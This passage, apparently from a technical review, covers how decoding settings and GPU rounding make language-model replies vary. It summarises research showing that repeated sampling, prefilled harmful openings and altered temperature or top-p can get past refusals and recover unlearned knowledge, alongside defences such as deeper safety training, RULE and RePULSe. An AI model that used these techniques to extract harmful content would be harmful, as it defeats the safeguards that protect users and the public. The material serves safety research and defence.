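When Larsen mixed the temperatures and used all twenty replies as the reference, a sample of one reply matched the majority label 92.5% of the time, a sample of three 95.1% and a sample of ten 97.8%. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because the sampled replies are part of the reference. A majority label also hides rare failures. If a model complies with a dangerous request in two replies out of twenty, the majority label is refusal, and a sample containing only refusals counts as correct.

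All four models are small by current standards. Larsen leaves open whether models with 70 billion or more weights, or commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude, are equally unstable.

### More toxicity, less compliance

Scholten and colleagues drew far more replies per request, sampling 1,024 with top-p set to 0.9. They tested three small open models, Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection. A classifier estimated the probability that each reply was toxic. In all three models, the sampled replies had higher average toxicity than the greedy reply.

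They also calculated an upper bound on the chance that the next reply to a given request would be harmful. If none of n sampled replies is harmful, the bound is

1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With their values of α = 0.01 and n = 1,024, the bound is about 0.45%. A model that refuses a request 1,024 times in a row could therefore still comply about once in 220 tries.

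Larsen's average compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. This is compatible with the previous result, though it appears to show the opposite, because the effect of sampling depends on the prompt. Sampling can only add compliant replies if the model refuses under greedy decoding, and can only add non-compliant ones if it complies.

Suppose that under greedy decoding a model refuses 94 prompts out of 100 and complies with the other six. At temperature 1, it complies 1% of the time with each of the 94 and a third of the time with each of the six. The average compliance rate falls from 6% to about 2.9%, but the number of prompts that can produce a compliant reply rises from six to 100. Larsen's prompts included many that the models often answered, especially the copyright requests, so the average compliance rate could fall.

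Less coherent text may also have lowered compliance at temperature 1, as Larsen suggests. Larsen let the model sample very unlikely tokens, whereas Scholten and colleagues excluded them with top-p. Scholten and colleagues also measured toxicity rather than compliance, and a reply can be toxic without helping the user do anything.

A model can be stable without being safe, since one that complied with every harmful request would have a perfect stability score. Among Larsen's four models, Gemma flipped on the fewest prompts, but it also refused least often (in 78.5% of replies) and fully complied in about 7%. Qwen 3 flipped on the most prompts, but it refused in 92.5% of replies and fully complied in about 1%.

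Larsen recommends low temperatures where safety is critical. Lowering the temperature makes behaviour more consistent, but as the previous section's examples showed, it also favours the most likely opening, even if that opening is compliant. In Larsen's results, compliance was lowest at the temperature that produced the most flips.

Larsen also reports that within each model, prompts with higher compliance rates were less stable, and interprets this as the model wavering on borderline requests. Part of the correlation follows from how the two measures are defined. A prompt that the model always refuses has a compliance rate of 0 and a stability of 1. Most prompts are of this kind, so almost any level of compliance comes with lower stability.

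A prompt that gets a model to comply once often does so repeatedly. Larsen found at least one compliant reply for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, and estimated that in the median case among those 454, a user would need to ask only twice to get one. These figures cover only failures common enough to show up in twenty replies, so a prompt that succeeds once in 10,000 tries would almost certainly have counted as reliably refused.

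### Knowledge that returns when a model is sampled

Greedy decoding can also hide knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. Unlearning is extra training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as private data or facts useful for making a weapon, while keeping the rest. Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested the training had worked. But when Scholten and colleagues sampled its answers, the upper bound on the chance of a correct answer was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

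Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, studied how this risk grows when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing reply among k replies. If each reply independently reveals the answer with probability p, and the score is 1 for a reply that reveals it and 0 otherwise, then

leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model reveals the answer to a question in 1% of sampled replies, the chance that at least one reply reveals it is 0.01 with one sample (leak@1) and 0.72 with 128 samples (leak@128). Under greedy decoding, if the most likely reply does not reveal the answer, the score stays at zero no matter how many times the tester asks.

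Reisizadeh and colleagues ran one of their tests on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, so a model can learn the facts about them only from the test's own training material. They started with a one-billion-weight Llama model trained on facts about all 200 and applied several unlearning methods to make it forget 20 of them. They drew 200 replies to each question and used a separate program to check whether each reply implied the correct answer. The table gives some of their results at temperature 1 without top-p. NPO and BLUR-NPO are two of the unlearning methods.

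| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| After NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| After BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

The last row is a reason to be cautious about Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. A model that had never seen the facts produced a correct answer to 62% of the questions within 128 replies, so much of the measured leakage must come from guesses or errors in the automatic check. After NPO, the model scored 0.12 above this control at 128 replies, which suggests that some knowledge remained. After BLUR-NPO, it scored below the control at every number of replies.

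An example from a second test, about news articles, shows how guessing can look like leakage. A model that had never trained on the article was asked which number would replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, a town in Poland. It gave the correct answer, 669, in the most revealing of its 64 replies.

Top-p had a greater effect than temperature. As the number of replies grew, leakage on the TOFU questions stayed nearly constant with top-p at 0.2, even at temperature 1, but increased with top-p at 1, even at temperature 0.2. A top-p of 0.2 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%, so it often amounts to greedy decoding whatever the temperature.

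A third test, which used four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, gave a null result for the unlearning method NPO. After NPO, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 26% at every setting and every number of replies, close to the 25% expected from chance. But the training had damaged the model. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added an "I don't know" option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when they asked for answers in its own words, it wrote gibberish. Another unlearning method, RMU, left the model able to answer, and its leakage rose with more sampling.

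Greedy tests were still useful for comparing methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the ranking of methods under greedy decoding mostly held under sampling. One exception was LoUK, which leaked less than BLUR-NPO on the TOFU questions in a single reply but more over 128 replies. Scholten and colleagues also found pairs of unlearned models that had the same greedy score on a question but very different distributions of sampled answers.

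Reisizadeh and colleagues also traced how a forgotten answer comes back. Greedy decoding avoids the answer's first token, but sampling sometimes picks it, and the model then gives high probabilities to the tokens that complete it.

### How deep safety training goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe a similar mechanism for refusals in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment.

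Refusals tend to begin in the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. Qi and colleagues then took the base version of the model, which had no safety training, and started its replies with a short refusal phrase. This reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both base models could already complete a refusal, so safety training could achieve much of its effect by making them start one.

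To see whether training had taken this shortcut, they compared each safety-trained model with its base version at every position in a set of harmful answers. At position t, the difference is

KL(π_aligned(· | x, y before t) ‖ π_base(· | x, y before t))

where x is the request and y the harmful answer. The KL divergence is the same measure that appears in the training penalty described earlier. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model assigned probabilities much as the base model did. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

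This would explain why temperature and seed matter so much for some prompts. The chance of a harmful answer is roughly the chance of a compliant opening multiplied by the chance that the model then continues to comply. In an earlier example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the chance of a compliant opening from 1% to 9.1%. If the model then continues to comply 90% of the time, the chance of a harmful answer is 8.2%. If safety training had reduced that 90% to 5%, the chance of a harmful answer would be less than 0.5%. Qi and colleagues use their account to explain a 2023 finding that changing decoding settings alone could undo refusals in open models.

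They attribute the shallowness to how developers train models. People who write example refusals do not begin with a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. Reinforcement learning does not correct this because compliant openings are unlikely, so it rarely samples what follows them.

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that the KL penalty discourages changes beyond the first tokens. The formula for the optimum, given in the previous section, suggests that this is only part of the reason. After a compliant opening o, the optimum gives each continuation c a probability proportional to

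π_ref(c | o) exp(r(o, c)/β)

If every continuation has the same reward, the exponential cancels and training leaves the probabilities after the opening unchanged. But when rewards differ, the penalty alone permits a large change. Suppose the reference model returns to a refusal once in 1,000 times after a compliant opening, and the reward multiplies the odds of refusal by 891, as in the earlier example. At the optimum, the model would then refuse 47% of the time after that opening.

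Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a further explanation, based on training on written refusals, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They point out that a refusal becomes easy to predict once it has begun. In this training, the push on the correct token's logit is one minus the token's current probability, so a first token with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.99 and a later token with a probability of 99% gets a push of 0.01. They prove that if the base model becomes nearly certain of each later token, training barely changes those positions.

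Their measurements support a weaker version of this. They used 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions, then levelled off around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The mechanism can therefore explain why early tokens change more than later ones, but not why later ones would hardly change.

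A later paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), looked for tokens that still reflect the base model's preferences after safety training. It found more of them in harmful contexts than in harmless ones, in the first three positions (45 versus 30) and from the sixteenth position onward (35 versus 25). On this measure, training was incomplete at the start of the reply as well as later. But most of the tokens were punctuation and formatting, so the counts are weak evidence of whether the model would write something dangerous.

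Other researchers have trained models in which the change extends further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. It compared direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with a staged version of the same method. Between token positions 20 and 100, suppression across three models averaged 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one.

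*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but presents a method that makes a model assess the conversation before making a decision. Most of the change then appears during the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match the new one. The reply's safety still depends heavily on a few tokens, but they are no longer the opening words.

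*SAVeR²* (2026) describes a training method that rewards safe reasoning in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. On safety prompts, the trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high through both the reasoning and the final answer, while on general prompts it stayed low. High divergence shows only that training changed the probabilities, so a separate test of the replies is needed to show that they are safer. But these results suggest that shallowness comes from particular training methods and need not apply to every model that refuses.

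### Training against unlikely bad replies

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen safety training by teaching a model to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the example reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The rest of the time, it was an ordinary refusal. To preserve the model's other abilities, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with answers the model had given before this training.

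When they again supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the training reduced the rate of harmful replies from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. When they varied the decoding settings in search of a harmful reply, the share of requests that produced one fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. General quality dropped slightly, with the model's win rate against a fixed rival on ordinary instructions going from 51.8% to 49.5%. Further training on harmful examples could still undo the model's refusals.

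Scholten and colleagues took a different approach to unlearning, which was to make the model's answers less varied. They added a penalty on entropy, which for next-token probabilities q₁ to qₙ is

H = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + … + qₙ log qₙ)

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability. The entropy penalty applies to questions about knowledge the model should forget. For other questions, a smaller term with the opposite sign keeps the answers varied. An additional rule switches to greedy decoding when the model's average confidence in a reply exceeds 0.9.

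In tests on the TOFU questions with Phi-1.5, a stronger penalty reduced the variation in leakage to almost zero. The model's usefulness score fell only slightly, by at most 0.034 at the strongest setting. The penalty favours the most likely answer, as a low temperature does, so it helps only if that answer is safe.

Reisizadeh and colleagues retested the entropy penalty in combination with NPO. On the TOFU questions, leak@1 was 0.246 and leak@128 was 0.764, both slightly worse than with NPO alone. They used a different model from Scholten and colleagues and scored answers by meaning rather than by overlap in wording, so the two results are not directly comparable.

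After a first round of unlearning, their own method, RULE, samples many replies, picks out those that still reveal the answer, adds them to the material that the model should forget and trains again. On the TOFU questions, this lowered leak@1 to 0.001 and leak@128 to 0.041, and the model scored slightly higher than before unlearning on knowledge it was meant to keep. The leakage is far below the 0.622 of the model that was never trained on TOFU's fictional authors. RULE therefore seems to have taught the model to avoid correct answers that it would otherwise sometimes have guessed, rather than restoring the state it was in before it learned them.

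The news articles were harder to unlearn. On these, leak@128 was 0.68 with RULE and 0.94 with NPO, but RULE lowered the score on knowledge the model should keep from 0.32 to 0.20, while NPO lowered it only to 0.30.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) deals with harmful replies in general. It starts from the problem that reinforcement learning rarely samples unlikely bad replies, so progress on reducing them slows as the model improves.

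Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find the bad replies. If p(y) is the main model's current probability of a reply and r(y) its reward, the second model aims for the distribution

σ(y) = p(y) exp(−b × r(y)) / Z

where b sets how strongly it favours low rewards and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as the optimum of KL-regularised training, but with the sign of the reward reversed. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of one in 100,000 and a reward 10 points lower than a refusal, which accounts for the rest. With b = 1, its odds increase by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and it makes up 18% of the target distribution. At each step, the training software applies ordinary reinforcement learning to replies from the main model. It then uses the second model to obtain harmful replies and lowers the main model's probability of producing them.

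Zhao and colleagues first tested this on a very small model with one prompt and replies of at most two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of a bad reply exactly. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept reducing it. Average reward was almost the same for all methods.

They then used each method to train models with 135 million and one billion weights on 20,000 prompts, and compared how the methods traded average reward against the frequency of bad replies. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off for both models, though for the smaller one only where bad replies were already rare. In a test with ten prompts, it also seemed to make the models more resistant to an automated attack. The researchers counted a reply as bad if the reward function used in training scored it below a threshold, so they may have missed some harmful replies.

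Each RePULSe training step takes about twice as much computation as a step of ordinary reinforcement learning. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so the main model received half as many updates under RePULSe. Having fewer updates did little harm when training was close to finished. With a weaker KL penalty, where the models still had much room to improve, RePULSe performed much worse than standard methods given the full number of updates.

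It is unclear whether the method would work for a large commercial model. Replies in the experiments were at most 100 tokens long, and Zhao and colleagues expect that a model that rarely produces bad replies at the start would give the second model little to learn from. The second model is also a risk, because it is meant to write harmful text and a capable version could do damage if someone stole or released it.

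## Why greedy decoding can give different replies to the same prompt

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, yet Larsen saw some labels change at temperature 0, and Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different replies when it sent the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding. Much of this variation starts with rounding in the model's arithmetic.

### How the order of addition changes a logit

Computers store a language model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a format that keeps three. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but this format rounds it to 1,250. In a longer sum, the rounding error depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers.

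Real formats do the same in binary. BF16, a common format for running language models, uses 16 bits per number, and the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 and 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.

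FP32, which uses 32 bits, gives the same total in both orders, because the gap between 1 and the next number it can represent is only about 0.0000001. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the last digits of the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 still depend on the order.

A language model computes its logits through many sums, often with thousands of terms each. It usually runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that divide work among many processors called cores. A GPU runs small programs called kernels, each of which handles one kind of operation, such as multiplying two matrices. How a kernel splits a sum among the cores can depend on how much other work there is.

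Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, explain this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, and a GPU with two cores. If the row is the only one in the batch, giving it to one core would leave the other idle. The kernel therefore splits the row, and the GPU computes

(a + b) + (c + d)

If the batch has four rows, both cores are busy without splitting anything, and one core adds the whole row from left to right:

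((a + b) + c) + d

Suppose a is 1, the other three numbers are 0.003, and the cores round to BF16 after every addition. In the batch of one, a + b rounds to 1 and c + d is 0.006, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. In the batch of four, each 0.003 is too small to change the running total, which stays at 1.

Servers constantly change the batch size by adding new requests and removing finished ones between tokens, so a single reply can be generated at many different batch sizes. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, point out that the numbers from other users' requests never enter the calculation for a given user's token. Those requests affect only how the GPU arranges the work.

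### How a small difference grows

Under greedy decoding, a rounding difference can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, like "eggs" and "butter" in the earlier recipe. Yuan and colleagues recorded the probabilities at the point where two greedy answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the decoder picked "have".

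A single rounding step could close the gap of almost six percentage points in the first run if the software stored the two words' logits in BF16 and they were between 16 and 32. The odds between the words are 1.133 to 1, which corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between their logits, and BF16 represents numbers in that range in steps of exactly 0.125.

Once one token differs, the model computes every later token from a different context. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

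That first split accounts for little of the variation. The most common complete reply appeared only 78 times, so most of the 992 replies must have diverged from one another later in their 1,000 tokens.

Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then on a server that batched them as they arrived, with 512 tokens per reply. The two versions of a reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched throughout. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens. This result exaggerates the change in meaning because the comparison is position by position. If one version contains an extra word, the later tokens no longer line up, even when the rest of the text is the same.

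Longer replies are more likely to differ between runs. If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of changing, a 500-token reply has a 39% chance of changing somewhere, and a 10,000-token reply is almost certain to change. Models that write long reasoning before they answer are therefore more likely to give different replies, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' two most likely tokens were often very close in probability.

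### Parallel threads or batch size

Researchers agree that rounding in a sum depends on the order of addition, but they disagree about why that order changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes to how the GPU schedules its threads, the streams of instructions it runs in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause.

The thread explanation is correct for kernels that use atomic addition, in which each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on which cores finish first, so the same kernel can give different totals for the same input. But according to Thinking Machines Lab, the forward pass, the computation that turns a context into logits, normally contains no atomic additions. Its kernels either give a whole sum to one core or combine the parts in a fixed order. Gond and colleagues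 also report that forward-pass kernels do not use atomic addition.

To support its view, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. Every result matched to the last bit, even though many threads were running in parallel. The lab then calculated the first row of another matrix product twice, once alone and once with 2,047 other rows, and the two results differed. Finally, it repeated the Feynman test with kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

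A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests the GPU processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that most services give different replies to the same prompt because their kernels are not batch-invariant and the number of users keeps changing.

Yuan and colleagues compared different hardware and batch sizes instead of repeating one setup many times, so their results are what either explanation would predict and can't settle the disagreement. The Feynman test is much stronger evidence about variation on a single server, because fixing the order for all batch sizes removed the variation completely. However, it covered only one prompt and one model, and replies from a service that does use atomic additions could still vary for the reason Yuan and colleagues give.

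Other parts of a server's schedule matter besides batch size. Servers often split a long prompt into chunks, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began the same way. Either can change how a kernel groups the terms of a sum. When a model is split across several GPUs, they add their partial results together, and one common method does this in an order that depends on the request's position in the batch.

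### Hardware, number formats and experts

Repeating a test on another machine introduces further differences. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500, a set of 500. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with finer steps than BF16 but a smaller range. The first two models in the table write out long reasoning.

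| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The figure of 9.15 amounts to a typical difference of only about three problems, because each AIME problem is worth 3.33 points. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point, even though more than 90% of its answers differed in wording between configurations. Many of the differently worded answers must therefore have reached the same result. With FP32, 2.2% of the answers differed in wording.

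Reply length varied much more. For the same model on AIME, its average standard deviation was about 9,200 tokens in BF16 and zero in FP32. A researcher measuring how much a new method shortens a model's reasoning could mistake the effect of a different GPU for an effect of the method.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how much the probability of the top token varied before the replies diverged. In BF16, this probability tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S.

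Near-ties can also matter inside mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large models. In some layers of these models, a router scores several blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If rounding reverses the order of two closely scored experts, the token passes through different weights, and the logits may change by much more than the original rounding error.

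Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch. Other users' tokens could then fill the available places and push a token to a different expert, even if every sum were done in the same order. Replies from Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, became identical when Thinking Machines Lab changed the kernels, so routing was not a separate source of variation in that test.

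Customers of commercial services usually can't see any of this. Atil and colleagues repeatedly sent the same tasks to hosted models, using settings that should have made the replies deterministic. Zhao and colleagues, summarising the work in the CoRun paper, say that every hosted model's replies varied and that the gap between the best and worst available results reached 70%. Joshi and colleagues say the same group found double-digit changes in accuracy.

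The larger figure appears to compare each question's best answer across all runs with its worst, rather than one complete run with another. If a model answered each of 70% of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, the gap would be 70 points even if every run had the same score. Joshi and colleagues add that final answers, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test, tend to be much more stable than the text around them. If a hosted model gives different replies to repeated requests, a user can't tell from the replies alone whether the cause is rounding or something else, such as an unannounced change of weights.

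### Why sampling is less sensitive

The softmax formula limits how much rounding can change the probabilities from which a decoder samples. Suppose rounding changes every logit by at most e. The numerator for token i is exp(zᵢ/T), so it changes by a factor between exp(−e/T) and exp(e/T). The same is true of each term in the denominator, and therefore of their sum. In the worst case, the numerator rises by the full factor while the denominator falls by it. If pᵢ is the old probability and p′ᵢ the new one, then

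exp(−2e/T) ≤ p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≤ exp(2e/T)

The table gives the upper limit for shifts of 0.01 and 0.125. The BF16 step in the example above is 0.125.

| Temperature | Largest factor, e = 0.01 | Largest factor, e = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 72 billion |

At temperature 1, shifting each logit by up to 0.01 can raise a probability of 10% to at most 10.2%. The same shifts can have a larger effect at lower temperatures. In greedy decoding, which is the limit as temperature approaches zero, they can change a token's chance of selection from zero to one. If the openings of a refusal and a compliant reply are nearly tied, this can switch the reply from one to the other.

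Under greedy decoding, one run always picks "know" and the other always picks "have". With sampling at temperature 1, the chance of "know" is 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in the other, so a tester would need several thousand samples from each run to detect the difference reliably.

This limit applies to each token, so it compounds over a sequence. A shift of 0.01 at temperature 1 can change the probability of a particular five-token sequence by a factor of at most 1.11. Over 500 tokens, the limit is about 22,000, although real errors would partly cancel. The probability of refusing is less affected than the probability of an exact reply, since the first few tokens often determine whether a model refuses.

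Top-p can cause jumps again, as it did in the earlier example with rising temperature. If rounding moves the probability of a refusal opening from just above the top-p threshold to just below it, a compliant opening that was impossible becomes possible. The limit also doesn't restrict the size of e, and a switch between experts could make e much larger than a rounding step.

Sampled replies can change even with a fixed seed. The decoder draws the same random number but picks a different token if the boundary between two tokens has moved past that number. For "know" and "have", the boundary moves by about three percentage points, so roughly 3% of random numbers would give a different word. The rest of the reply is then effectively a fresh sample.

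This helps to explain what Yuan and colleagues found when they sampled at a temperature of 0.7. They compared six configurations by averaging accuracy over 64 runs of the 30 AIME problems. The averages had standard deviations between 0 and 0.88 points, and they attribute most of this variation to limited numerical precision. But drawing new samples from an unchanged distribution could by itself produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points. Rounding may have made the replies diverge without noticeably changing how often the models were right. Consistent with this, average accuracy did not always vary more with BF16 than with FP32 in this test.

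### Kernels that always add in the same order

Engineers can make a server's replies repeatable by rewriting its kernels to be batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab concentrated on the three operations that add numbers together, because operations that process each number separately normally need no change.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. An ordinary kernel gives each token's list to one core when there are plenty of tokens, and splits each list across several cores when there are too few tokens to keep the cores busy. The batch-invariant version never splits the lists, so some cores sit idle when the batch is small, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

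Matrix multiplication takes most of the computing time. Ordinary kernels divide the result into tiles and assign each tile to a core. For small batches, they may also split the sums inside a tile or use hardware instructions that add in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab used one tile size and one instruction for all batches, which made its multiplications about 20% slower than the standard library's. Gond and colleagues tested this kernel on matrices of the size used in Llama 3.1 8B and found that its peak speed was 63% lower than the standard library's. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the hardware and the shape of the matrices.

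Attention is the hardest of the three. It lets the model draw on earlier tokens by computing a weighted sum over the context. In a long conversation this sum is too slow for one core, so the kernel splits it into pieces. Ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces according to how busy the GPU is. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of each piece instead. For a context of 1,000 tokens, an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250, while the lab's batch-invariant kernel always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

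The kernel must also treat stored and new tokens alike. Suppose it works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens already in memory and 48 new ones. Handling them separately takes five blocks, three for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, but handling all 128 together takes four. Thinking Machines Lab's version puts the new tokens into memory first, so the tokens are always divided into blocks the same way.

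These changes slow the server down. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short replies with an eight-billion-parameter model on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a deterministic version that used a better attention kernel. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second.

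This slowdown affects every request in the batch, even if only one user needs a repeatable reply. In another test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

The LLM-42 method uses the ordinary kernels and checks the results afterwards. The server generates a group of tokens in the usual way. It then runs the model over that group again in a batch of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. If all the tokens match, the server releases them to the user. If the third token differs, for example, the server keeps the first two, takes the third from the check and discards the rest. It also replaces the stored results from the first run with those from the check, because small differences there could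 affect later tokens.

When two words are nearly tied, LLM-42's check always selects the same one, but not necessarily the one that would score higher in exact arithmetic.

LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary speed, when one of the 11 requests required determinism. When every request required it, LLM-42 regenerated between 0% and 11% of the tokens, depending on the workload.

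CoRun, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses ordinary kernels and needs no second check. Most of these kernels add in the same order when the batch size is the same, so the server processes each prompt by itself and then generates replies in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. On three large models, this produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. CoRun suits large jobs such as evaluations. When only one request is active, most of the computation goes into dummy entries, and CoRun can be slower than batch-invariant kernels.

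These methods can also make sampling repeatable. CoRun attaches the random number generator to the request, so the request gets the same random numbers wherever it sits in the batch. Zhao and colleagues tested this at temperature 0.6 with 32 prompts per model, running each prompt alone and in a batch of 32. The tokens and their probabilities matched exactly. However, the replies were at most eight tokens long, too short to show a divergence as late as the one in the greedy replies about Feynman, which first differed at the 103rd token. Zhao and colleagues also prove that longer replies will match if the kernels behave as they describe.

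Another approach is to reduce the rounding errors. Running everything in FP32 does this but takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation, using 34% less memory than full FP32. LayerCast does not guarantee identical replies, but fewer than 3.4% diverged across configurations, far fewer than with BF16 alone.

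CoRun's guarantee, by contrast, holds only for the same hardware, software, number format and number of GPUs. Two companies with different setups could therefore each run the same weights repeatably and still get different greedy replies to the same prompt.

### When training and serving use different arithmetic

Rounding can also affect the weights. In reinforcement learning, developers often use a fast serving program to generate replies and a separate training program to calculate how likely the model was to produce them and adjust the weights. Both programs load the same weights, but their kernels add numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their probabilities differ slightly.

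Standard training formulas assume that the replies come from the model in training. Thinking Machines Lab points out that this is not quite true when the program that generates the replies and the program that trains the model compute different probabilities. The difference can build up over a long reply. If one program gives each of 4,000 tokens a probability 0.1% higher than the other does, the probability of the whole reply differs by a factor of about 54.

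One remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each sample's influence by its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the serving program. Another is to make the two programs' results identical to the last bit. Thinking Machines Lab compared these options by training a model on mathematics problems with replies of up to 4,096 tokens. Without any correction, the reward collapsed partway through training, around when the KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities rose sharply. Training went smoothly with either remedy. The divergence mostly stayed around 0.001 with importance weighting and was zero throughout with identical arithmetic.

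Identical arithmetic was therefore enough for stable training in this experiment, but not necessary. The experiment covered only one model and one task, so it doesn't show how often the mismatch causes a collapse. It also didn't test safety training, although developers who train refusals with the same pair of programs would face the same mismatch.

### Whether determinism hides risk

Joshi and colleagues oppose efforts to make replies repeatable. They argue that a language model is a distribution over replies, and that insisting on one reply per prompt hides what else the model might do. They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means the same prompt always gives exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means repeated sampling gives the same frequencies, such as the same refusal rate, even if individual replies differ. Semantic stability means the meaning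 or outcome stays the same when the wording of the prompt or reply changes.

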